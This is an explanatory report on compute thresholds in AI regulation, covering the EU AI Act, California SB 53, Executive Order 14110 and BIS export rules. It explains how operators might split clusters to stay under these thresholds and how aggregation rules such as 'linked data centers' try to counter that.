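# Splitting AI compute to stay under regulatory thresholds, and aggregation rules against it

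## Which thresholds apply to AI clusters, and what splitting does to them

Several governments have written rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that apply only above a stated amount of computing power. Some of these rules measure the total computation used to train a model. Others measure how fast a group of chips could calculate if every chip ran at full speed. The owner of a large installation can avoid this second kind of threshold by dividing the installation into smaller ones that each fall below it, while keeping the same chips. The same problem arises in tax, merger and pollution law, where the usual remedy is an aggregation rule, which specifies which separate sites, companies or transactions an authority must add together before it applies the threshold.

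Structuring means dividing an activity to stay under a reporting threshold, a term from the law on reporting cash payments. Compute structuring is dividing AI workloads or hardware for the same purpose. Operators also spread chips over several sites for ordinary reasons, such as electricity supply, so an aggregation rule has to deal with both kinds of division.

### Chips, clusters and units

According to the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, "compute" commonly means either the hardware that runs AI systems or the amount of calculation a task uses. The hardware consists mainly of AI chips, processors that carry out many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, is a common yardstick. No single chip can train a leading model in a useful time,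 so developers connect thousands of them with fast network links. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one job.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The number of FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the rate at which hardware can do it. The same article likens the number of FLOP to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. A threshold in FLOP applies to a planned or finished piece of work, while a threshold in FLOP/s applies to equipment, whether or not anyone is using it. Real clusters run well below their rated maximum because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. The share of the maximum that a training run achieves is its utilisation, often between 30% and 50%.

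Authorities need evidence about the machines before they can apply a threshold of either kind. One source is attestation, which is signed evidence, rooted in hardware, of what a machine is, how it is configured or what it runs. Typically, a chip signs a statement with a secret key installed at the factory, and a verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A signature can establish that a machine is a genuine H100. Deciding whether that H100 belongs to the same cluster as another one across the road also requires a legal rule about what counts as one cluster.

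### Thresholds on models

A model-level threshold attaches obligations to a model or its developer once training has used more than a stated amount of compute, wherever the training took place. Training compute is a useful measure because it roughly tracks what a model can do and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends it only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

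The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and treats it as a model with systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25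 FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold.

How a provider should count is the subject of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). In their annex the European Commission (2025) gives a formula for estimating training compute from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration of use in seconds, H the peak performance of each chip in FLOP/s, and U the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. The formula has no term for location, so 30,000 chips in one hall and 10,000 in each of three cities give the same N. Slow links between the cities may well lower U, but then the same training takes longer and L rises to match. Splitting the work across sites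 therefore does not take a model out of a rule of this kind.

A developer could also try to divide the work into pieces that do not look like training. Whether this works depends on which compute the rule counts. The European Commission asks providers, as a general rule, to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of non-public synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. If a developer merges the parameters of several models, the compute used to train each one counts. The treatment of merging matters because Harned had suggested, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, that merging might make a model's training compute hard to determine.

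In distillation, a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one. The guidelines still let the provider leave the compute that trained the large model out of the smaller model's total. Harned described how a company could therefore keep the large model off the EU market and sell only the small one, which is nearly as capable. He added that this might fail because the AI Act allows classification by a model's capabilities as well as by its compute.

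California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer who trains a model in stages therefore has to add up the compute from every stage.

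The Act is less clear about compute split between companies. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute on it to meet the threshold. Suppose one company uses 6 × 10^25 operations on a model, and a second takes it over and uses another 6 × 10^25. The model has passed 10^26, but on a literal reading neither company has used that much. The Act's rule for adding affiliates together applies to revenue. The heavier duties fall on a developer that, with its affiliates (persons who control one another or are under common control), took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* suggests that "affiliates" may include major investors. A court could read the compute provision broadly enough to add affiliates'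 compute together too, though the wording does not require this.

New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Its obligations begin on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 article on Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

### The cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110

A cluster-level threshold attaches obligations to the hardware or its operator once computing capacity or the number of chips exceeds a set limit. The best-known definition comes from Executive Order 14110 (official text on govinfo), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power.

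Until the Secretary wrote a more detailed definition, a cluster had to meet all three of these conditions. Its machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter", they had to be transitively connected by data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and the cluster had to have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. A chain of links counts as a transitive connection, so if machine A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the same set, even without a direct link from A to C.

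An operator with 120,000 H100s in one data centre, each rated at the usual 989 trillion operations per second, has a combined capacity of about 1.19 × 10^20 operations per second and must report. If the operator splits the same chips evenly between two data centres, each has a capacity of about 5.9 × 10^19 and neither meets the definition. Connecting the two with a very fast cable would make no difference, because the chips would still not be in a single data centre, as the first condition requires. Harned noted that advances in distributed training might let developers train frontier models without triggering the order's requirements on clusters.

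Regulators still have a reason to want cluster thresholds. A cluster exists before training begins, occupies a building and draws power, so an outsider has some chance of finding it without the developer's records. Counting training operations depends much more on those records. California's law reflects the same concern on the model side. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to consider, among other factors, whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

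The order also had a rule that combined an operations threshold with cluster conditions. For reports by US cloud providers on foreign customers, it provisionally treated a model as having potential capabilities for malicious cyber activity if training required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the same three conditions. The general reporting duty, in a separate clause, had no cluster condition, though Harned cites the cloud-provider clause as if it limited the order's 10^26 threshold for models in general. The difference matters for drafting because tying an operations threshold to a single data centre lets developers avoid it by splitting training across sites, which would not work if the rule counted operations regardless of location.

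None of this is in force. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the US Code on CounselStack. Another order that month, also on govinfo, required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. An export rule of November 2026 has its own aggregation wording.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

Before the revocation, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting rule. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, changed several parts of the definition of a cluster.

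| Element | Executive Order 14110 | Commerce proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A single data centre | No condition |
| Connection | Transitive, by data-centre networking | Transitive, by data-centre networking |
| Link speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Sparsity | No provision | Excluded |
| One multiplication plus one addition | No provision | Counts as two operations |
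| Status in late 2026 | Revoked | Never finalised |

The order counted transitively connected machines as one cluster only if they were in a single data centre. The proposal kept transitive connection but dropped co-location. For example, three data centres might each have 40,000 H100s, with sufficiently fast links between the first and second and between the second and third. Under the order, these were three clusters, each below the threshold. Under the proposal, they could have been one cluster of 120,000 chips, above the threshold. The proposal therefore moved from a site test, which joins facilities because they are near each other, towards a functional link, which joins them because they work together.

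It is uncertain how far the draft regulation went toward treating linked sites as one cluster. It removed the co-location requirement but kept the phrase "data center networking" without defining it. An operator could have argued that a fibre line between two towns is not data center networking, and if that argument had succeeded, co-location would in effect still have been required. In the explanatory part of the same document, BIS called the link simply "networking", which favours the wider reading, but it did not discuss the removal of co-location. The higher speed threshold also limited the change, since sites joined by a 200 Gbit/s link would have stayed separate. The draft did not specify whether the threshold applied to each channel or to the whole connection. A long-distance connection often bundles many channels, and it might fall short of 300 Gbit/s on each channel while greatly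 exceeding it in total.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, had a similar definition. It used the order's figures for networking and capacity and, as Harned observed, did not require the cluster to be in a single data centre.

The proposal barely addressed ownership. It covered US citizens, permanent residents, persons located in the United States and entities organised under US law, including their foreign branches. A commentary on Mondaq noted that the proposal did not mention subsidiaries and inferred that they were not covered. That seems right for a subsidiary organised abroad. A subsidiary organised in Delaware would itself be a US entity, but nothing in the proposal would add its chips to its parent's.

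The draft was also weak on training split over time. It applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, and a run could be any process by which a model learns from data, from the first pre-training to later fine-tuning. It did not specify whether two successive runs on the same model count as one, a point California's law settles expressly. Companies would have had to report every quarter on their plans for the following six months, which would have given early warning but would not have combined the compute of successive runs.

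BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. AGORA's entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still lists the rule as a proposal.

### What 10^20 operations per second means in chips

The European Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for an H100 in one of its worked examples. That is the chip's rating for dense 16-bit arithmetic, where "16-bit" is the length of the numbers and "dense" means that the chip takes no shortcuts. Dividing the threshold by the rating gives

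10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips.

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on the kind of arithmetic. Shorter, 8-bit numbers roughly double an H100's peak, which puts the threshold at about 50,500 chips. Sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation, doubles the advertised peak again and lowers the count to about 25,300. The Commerce proposal ruled out the sparse figure, but neither it nor the order specified a number length. Leaving the length open invites a dispute over a factor of two in the chip count, even if no one splits a cluster.

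The cluster threshold is also much higher than it looks beside the model thresholds. Thirty thousand H100s have a peak capacity of about 3 × 10^19 operations per second, less than a third of the cluster threshold. At 40% utilisation they perform

30,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 1.19 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

and at that rate they reach 10^26 FLOP in about 8.4 million seconds, or 97 days. They pass the EU's 10^25 in under ten days. Given a whole year, about 8,000 H100s are enough for 10^26. A cluster that only just meets the order's definition, by contrast, needs about 29 days.

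In the example of 120,000 chips split across three data centres, each site has 40,000 chips and could train a model past 10^26 FLOP in about 73 days without the other two. The operator could therefore train a frontier-scale model on hardware that no cluster threshold covers, without solving the harder technical problem of training across distant sites. A regulator could lower the threshold, but to catch every site capable of 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, the threshold would have to fall to about 8 × 10^18 operations per second, some 8% of the order's figure. It would then cover many more operators. An aggregation rule is the alternative for a regulator who wants to keep the number of reporting companies small.

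### Four ways to split and four questions for the rule

An operator can bring an installation of 120,000 H100s under a 10^20 threshold in four ways, and may combine them. The simplest is to divide the chips among three sites, with 40,000 at each. This works only if the rule counts the sites separately. Executive Order 14110 grouped chips by data centre, and the 2024 proposal grouped them, less clearly, by network link.

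A company can divide a cluster among legal entities without moving the machines. Three subsidiaries might each own 40,000 chips in the same hall, all on one network, so that the cluster exceeds the threshold but no single company possesses all of it. Compute can also be divided among unrelated providers. A developer might rent 40,000 chips from each of three cloud companies. Each provider sees a customer below the threshold, and the customer uses all 120,000 chips but owns none. In both cases, whether the threshold is met depends on whose compute the rule adds together. A rule can count chips by owner, by the person who controls the owners, or by the customer who uses the machines, and these methods can give three different totals for the same chips. The order required those who "acquire, develop, or possess" a cluster to report it, wording that fits owners much better than renters.

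A fourth way to split compute is over time. An operator can install chips in batches, or rent 60,000 of them for one quarter and a different 60,000 for the next, and never have more than the threshold at once. A capacity rule that applies only on a single date will miss the rentals, even though the work done over the two quarters may add up to one large training run. The rule must therefore set a period over which separate installations or rentals count together.

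Neither the order's reporting provisions nor the Commerce proposal contained an anti-avoidance clause, which would let an authority disregard an arrangement made to escape the rule. A rule that ignores the operator's purpose is easier to apply, and it treats a company that built three sites because no single grid connection was large enough the same as one that built three sites to avoid reporting. Distinguishing the two requires a test of purpose, and someone then has to prove why the company built where it did.

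## How plausible splitting is, and why honest operators also spread out

Dividing a cluster among several sites makes it less efficient, because the chips must then exchange data over longer and usually slower links. Few developers will accept a large loss of efficiency just to stay under a threshold. If the loss is small, evasion is a greater concern for rule-makers, but many operators will also spread out for reasons unrelated to the rule.

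### Why the chips have to communicate

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. In each step, every GPU processes its own slice of the data, shares its results with all the others, and updates the model in sync with them, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. One slow link can leave the rest of the chips idle. Distance adds about 5 milliseconds of delay per 1,000 km of optical fibre, but the volume of data is often the larger obstacle. Jaime Sevilla's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), published by the research institute Epoch AI, gives an extreme case in which training a model of 671 billion parameters with ordinary methods and a home upload speed of 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years.

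Low-communication methods let each group of chips work alone for many steps before the groups combine their results. Sevilla reports that the best known method, DiLoCo, can cut traffic between groups by a factor of up to 500 with only a small loss in quality. The loss grows with the number of groups, and going from one to eight has about the same effect as training with a third less compute. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to favor the kinds of attempts that score well, also needs less traffic because separate sites can generate the attempts independently.

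### A training run spread over 23 sites

In October 2025 Sevilla and Anton Troynikov examined a much larger case in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. They asked whether a company could carry out a 10-gigawatt training run, which needs more power than the largest US power plant can supply, by spreading it across several sites. Their hypothetical design placed a data centre near each of 23 gas-fired plants in the eastern United States that had roughly 300 to 800 megawatts each to spare, and joined the data centres in a ring with 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs, which at 30% utilisation could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the largest training run up to then.

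The study assumes ordinary synchronised training, without low-communication methods, which makes the case a hard test. Its hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and needs an update about every 4.8 seconds. The study allows the sites a quarter of a second to exchange results after each step, which would lengthen the run by at most 5% even if every chip sat idle during the exchange. The exchange fits within that allowance if neighbouring sites have a link of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. The signal takes about 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring of sites, and sending the data takes about another 190 milliseconds.

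A network of that size is cheap compared with the data centres it connects. Epoch AI estimated $290 million for the fibre and $120 million for the switches, against $90 billion to build the data centres and $150 billion for the server racks. The network would add less than 0.2% to the total cost, or less than 2% if it cost ten times the estimate.

The paper concludes that such a run is technically feasible, but that developers would still prefer a single large campus and would use several sites only when they could not get enough power at one. Using several sites means more links that can fail, more complicated software, and separate permits for each site. These conclusions are based on calculations, and nobody has built the system. The paper assumes that coordination inside each data centre is a solved problem, and it acknowledges that these particular power plants would probably not have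 that much spare capacity.

All 23 sites would have exceeded the threshold of 10^20 operations per second in Executive Order 14110. The smallest would have a peak of about 5.5 × 10^20 in 8-bit arithmetic and half that in 16-bit, both above the threshold. Keeping every site below it would take more than 180 sites. A rule that counted each site separately would thus have covered an operator of this size, though it would have badly understated the size of the whole system. Splitting is a more serious problem with operators whose total is only a few times the threshold, such as the one with 120,000 H100s, which needs just two sites to stay below it.

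### Sites that already train together

Google has trained models across data centres for several years. For Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, it combined groups of 4,096 of its own AI chips (TPUs) in multiple data centres. *Gemini* (2023) describes the network between them as fast enough for ordinary synchronised training. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google did the same for a later generation, with groups of 8,960 newer chips, which spent 93.4% of the run computing. Google attributed the lost time to reconfiguring the system after failures and to failed attempts to do so, and mentioned no loss from the links between data centres. A similar measure for the first Gemini, at a smaller scale, was 97%, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026).

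Google has not said how far apart these data centres were. Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5 used two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps on one campus, in which case the run is little evidence about training over long distances. Epoch AI also mentions an Nvidia experiment that tests distance better. In 2025 the company trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

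Since then, companies have built permanent networks for this purpose. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked new data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. It says it has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre and intends to run the sites as one system. The reason, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), is that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) gives the same reason for Google's new network. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), also at Google, write in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that the company can now use more than a million TPUs in "a single training cluster", although one network fabric of the new type links only about 134,000. A company's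 use of the word "cluster" is therefore a poor guide to what a regulator should count as one.

Meta's Prometheus system in Ohio joins several buildings, and Meta has already trained models on its first stage, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*. Smaller companies have also begun to link separate facilities. The network supplier DriveNets (2026) says that WhiteFiber, an AI infrastructure provider, has joined two GPU sites 52 miles apart to get around power limits at a single site. This is a vendor's claim, and the performance test in its announcement compared racks at the two sites, a much smaller test than a large training run. Estimates of how far such links can reach vary. Oracle engineer Kannan Raj put the range at 10 km to thousands of kilometres in RCR Wireless' *Scale-up, scale-out, scale-across take centerstage at OFC* (2026).

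An operator may have chips at several sites simply because it ran out of power at the first one. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the US grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also often prefer several smaller customers to one very large one that might go bankrupt. Neither having several sites nor having a fast link between them is evidence of avoidance, and a rule that treated either as suspicious would flag Google and Microsoft.

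Linked sites do not always work as one machine, because delay, congestion and lost data still reduce performance over long distances. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, a Tom's Hardware report from a supercomputing conference in November 2026, gives the same caution about joining two large GPU clusters.

### Compute structuring

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) considers what these techniques mean for someone who wants to avoid a rule, and first separates two arrangements that policy writers often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates the work across distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their chips and no central body is in charge. No project has yet eliminated central coordination entirely, but start-ups with that aim had trained models of about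 10 billion parameters over the internet by mid-2025, though these scored worse than others of similar size. The distinction matters for aggregation because an authority can attribute all the pieces of a distributed run to the organisation coordinating it, while a fully decentralised run might have no such organisation.

Kryś and colleagues consider a form of compute structuring that divides one training run among several cloud providers. They judge that low-communication methods have made this much more feasible, but say they are uncertain how likely anyone is to try it. They expect detection to be difficult unless cloud providers share information, and they think work on checking customers and monitoring workloads is moving too slowly. They make a good case that structuring is possible, but don't estimate how often it would be worthwhile, or for whom.

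Their example concerns thresholds on training FLOP, which still apply in full to a divided run, but no single provider can see the whole run. An authority can use an aggregation rule to add up pieces that each fall below a cluster threshold, or below the rental size at which providers must identify a customer, but the rule does not reveal pieces that nobody has reported.

Neither Kryś and colleagues nor Epoch AI's two studies report a confirmed case of a developer splitting compute to avoid an AI threshold. This is weak evidence that it has not happened. The Commerce Department never finalised its reporting rule for clusters, so US operators have had less reason to try, and a successful split might never be discovered. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concluded from a modelling exercise that distributed training could undermine rules that assume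 large, visible clusters, and that regulators should account for this in their rules.

### Whether decentralised training defeats thresholds

The policy writer Dean Ball argued against thresholds in autumn 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He used "decentralised" to mean training across several data centres, which Kryś and colleagues would call distributed. He thought thresholds would work less well over time anyway, because cheaper computing brings more companies over a fixed threshold and better methods let smaller models match older large ones. Training across sites would weaken thresholds further, because developers could conceal their total compute use.

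Ball's main example was a rule that makes data centres verify the identity of customers above a compute threshold. He argued that if the threshold is published, a customer can stay below it at each facility and avoid being identified. This is a strong objection to counting each facility separately, but a weaker one to thresholds in general, because a rule can add up what one customer rents everywhere if someone can collect the figures. Ball did not expect OpenAI or its main competitors to split their compute this way and was more concerned about some other actor. He cited no case of it happening. He also admitted that nobody knew whether a run could span data centres belonging to different companies, how many sites it could use, how far apart they could be, or whether it could combine different types of chip.

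In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, online by March 2025, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz said such fears were overstated. Only about a dozen companies owned enough data centre capacity to train frontier models, even counting all their sites together, and a government could track their chip purchases. Cloud providers already knew which clients rented large amounts of compute and could share that information. The article added that the fibre needed to join many small sites would be hard to lay unnoticed. It made an exception for reinforcement learning, which needs less communication and might one day be possible without large facilities and new fibre.

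Later evidence has removed some of Ball's technical doubts. Microsoft has linked sites 700 miles apart for training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that Google had trained a model of 12 billion parameters across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 Gbit/s, and had mixed two generations of chips in one run without losing quality. The model was small by current standards and one company ran the whole experiment, so it is still unclear whether a frontier run could span the data centres of several unrelated companies. But Google needed no new fibre between the regions, which weakens one of Transformer's arguments. The links were also far slower than the minimum in either Executive Order 14110 or the Commerce proposal, so neither definition would have counted the four regions as connected.

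The evidence since then favours Transformer's view of how many companies there are to watch, at least for the largest models. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the biggest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the biggest models of the day. The compute used in such runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold at the frontier. At those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Sevilla doubted that the networks behind them could gather enough chips this decade. WhiteFiber's project suggests that a smaller company can afford to connect two sites, but owning enough chips for a frontier model costs far more.

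Many thresholds, however, are well below the frontier and stay fixed as the frontier advances. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Epoch AI calculates that a training network of that capacity could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The comparison is generous, because Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's figures do not carry over directly to AI training. Still, the argument that authorities need to watch only a dozen companies is strongest for a high threshold that regulators keep raising. Under a lower or fixed threshold, more developers each year will be able to reach the total by combining pieces that are each too small to report.

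## Aggregation rules already written for AI compute

US export law has contained an aggregation rule for AI chips since 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. This interim final rule binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. It limits how much computing power data centres outside the United States can provide without a licence to companies from China and certain other countries. The limit applies to access at one data centre or across several linked ones, so an operator cannot stay below it just by spreading that access across linked sites. An earlier export rule and a draft treaty count chips together in different ways.

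### Why BIS began to count rented chips

Companies with headquarters in China already needed a US licence to buy the most advanced AI chips, but they could rent the same chips in other countries. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS confirmed that position in 2014. As BIS tightened controls on sales to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of importers of advanced US chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The new rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the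 BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control remote access. Congress has not passed the bill. A court challenge would probably threaten the duties on data centre operators more than those on chip exporters, since BIS has long controlled chip exports.

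### What requires a licence

The main provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. Anyone who exports covered chips, re-exports them between foreign countries, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that directly or indirectly gives, or will give, a covered company the use of more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is the US measure of a chip's computing power.

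A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore covered. The provision also applies to servers that contain the chips and to related software and technology. BIS decides applications case by case.

The limit applies to how much compute covered companies can access, whatever the size of the data centre. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can give a Chinese company access to 500 of them without exceeding the limit, but one with 1,000 H100s would exceed it if it gave the company access to 800. On a literal reading, once a data centre exceeds the limit, a supplier needs a licence to send it any covered chips, including chips meant for other customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)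 suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves covered companies from the rest.

The provision's text does not cover data centres inside the United States. According to National Law Review, the chips in them have not been exported, so the new rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting them. That reading does not settle whether chips at a US site count toward the total when the site is linked to one abroad. Data centres that US companies operate abroad are not exempt, according to WilmerHale.

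### Converting 12,000,000 TPP into chips

A chip's TPP is twice its peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the operation. A multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication plus one addition, hence the factor of two. For an H100, the calculation with 16-bit numbers is

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP.

The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but the bit length is half, so the result is again 15,832. The measure therefore avoids the dispute over number length, which Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 Commerce proposal did not resolve.

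Section 772.1 of the US export regulations defines "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance) as the sum of the TPP values of the specified chips or equipment in the relevant group, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them stay within the limit of 12,000,000 and 758 exceed it. National Law Review also converted the limit into numbers of chips for other hardware.

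| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack with 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack with 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The sum uses rated performance, with no deduction for slow links or idle time. Two linked sites that each provide a customer with 379 H100s together exceed the limit, as one hall with 758 would, even if the distance between them slows joint training.

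The limit is far below the roughly 101,000 H100s that would meet the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just short of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. They would take more than ten years to reach 10^26. A customer at the limit could still train a useful model or run an existing one for many users. BIS intends the rule to cover both training and running advanced models.

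### When data centres count as linked

Splitting a customer's chips among several sites reduces the total only if the sites are not "linked data centers". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, section 744.24(d)(2) defines these as facilities whose physical or digital networking infrastructure lets them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Sites share resources if, for example, one scheduling system can assign a job to chips at either site. They balance workloads if the operator shifts jobs or user requests from a busy site to a quieter one, and they replicate data if they keep copies of the same files or model.

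Law firms' summaries differ on whether sites must perform all three functions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and Morrison Foerster join the functions with "and", while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) joins them with "or". If one function is enough, two data centres that only store each other's backups might count as linked. Under Katten's summary, however, the sites must also act "as a unified whole", and storing backups alone hardly meets that description.

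If all three functions are necessary, some sites that train a model together might escape the rule. An operator that gives each of two sites a fixed half of the work shares resources between them and keeps a copy of the model at both, but arguably does not balance workloads. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes linked sites as operating as a single pooled resource, and the joint training run would count under that description. This reading seems closest to the rule's purpose, and it treats the three functions as signs that sites work as one. A rule-writer who copies the definition should state whether the list is cumulative, and an operator should check the exact wording of section 744.24(d)(2) before relying on either version.

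It is similarly unclear whether the sites must actually work together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the infrastructure has to enable joint operation, which suggests that the ability is enough. WilmerHale describes linked data centres as ones that share resources and workloads. If an operator had a fast connection between two sites but ran entirely separate jobs on them, the sites would be linked under Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's description but not under WilmerHale's.

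None of these accounts mentions a minimum link speed or a maximum distance. The definition can therefore cover arrangements that the earlier US definitions missed, such as Google's training experiment across four regions, and faster networks will not make it outdated. But large cloud providers routinely move jobs and copy data between sites, so a provider's entire foreign network could count as one group.

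The definition is less useful against a customer who rents from several unconnected providers. Suppose a Chinese company rents 600 H100s from each of three providers. Each provider supplies only about 9.5 million TPP, but the company has access to about 28.5 million. If it coordinates the three groups of chips with its own software, the sites may become digitally linked, but the providers and their chip suppliers might have no way of knowing.

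### Which customers the limit adds together

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether the rule requires a data centre operator that serves several companies from the listed countries to add their access together. In the preamble, the explanatory text before the regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes a data centre providing a significant volume of computing power to "an entity" in one passage and to "companies" in another. WilmerHale says BIS counts the access that companies within the rule's scope receive, which suggests one total for all of them. Katten refers to access by a single company and advises operators to track compute for each customer group.

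A good reason to keep separate totals for each customer is that BIS is concerned about training and running advanced models, and many unrelated customers with a few chips each pose little risk of that unless they cooperate. With a combined total, one customer's access could also require a licence merely because of who else rents from the same provider. The main argument for combining is that a company could otherwise divide its rental among affiliates or front companies. A limit for each corporate group would prevent the simplest version of this, but the ultimate-parent test, as these firms describe it, determines whether a company is covered, not whether two subsidiaries of the same parent share one limit. Until BIS clarifies this, an operator can be confident of compliance only if the combined total for all its covered customers stays below the limit.

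It is also unclear how much foreign control makes a company covered. The licence requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, but BIS expects suppliers to find out about any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. Holland & Knight thinks this extends the idea of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the covered entities even more broadly, including those that individuals in the listed countries own or control. A fixed percentage, like the 50% in BIS's separate Affiliates Rule, would be easier to apply but also easier to avoid by rearranging ownership. According to National Law Review, BIS says it asks about ownership to keep companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings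 or spinoffs".

### Customers' customers and the knowledge standard

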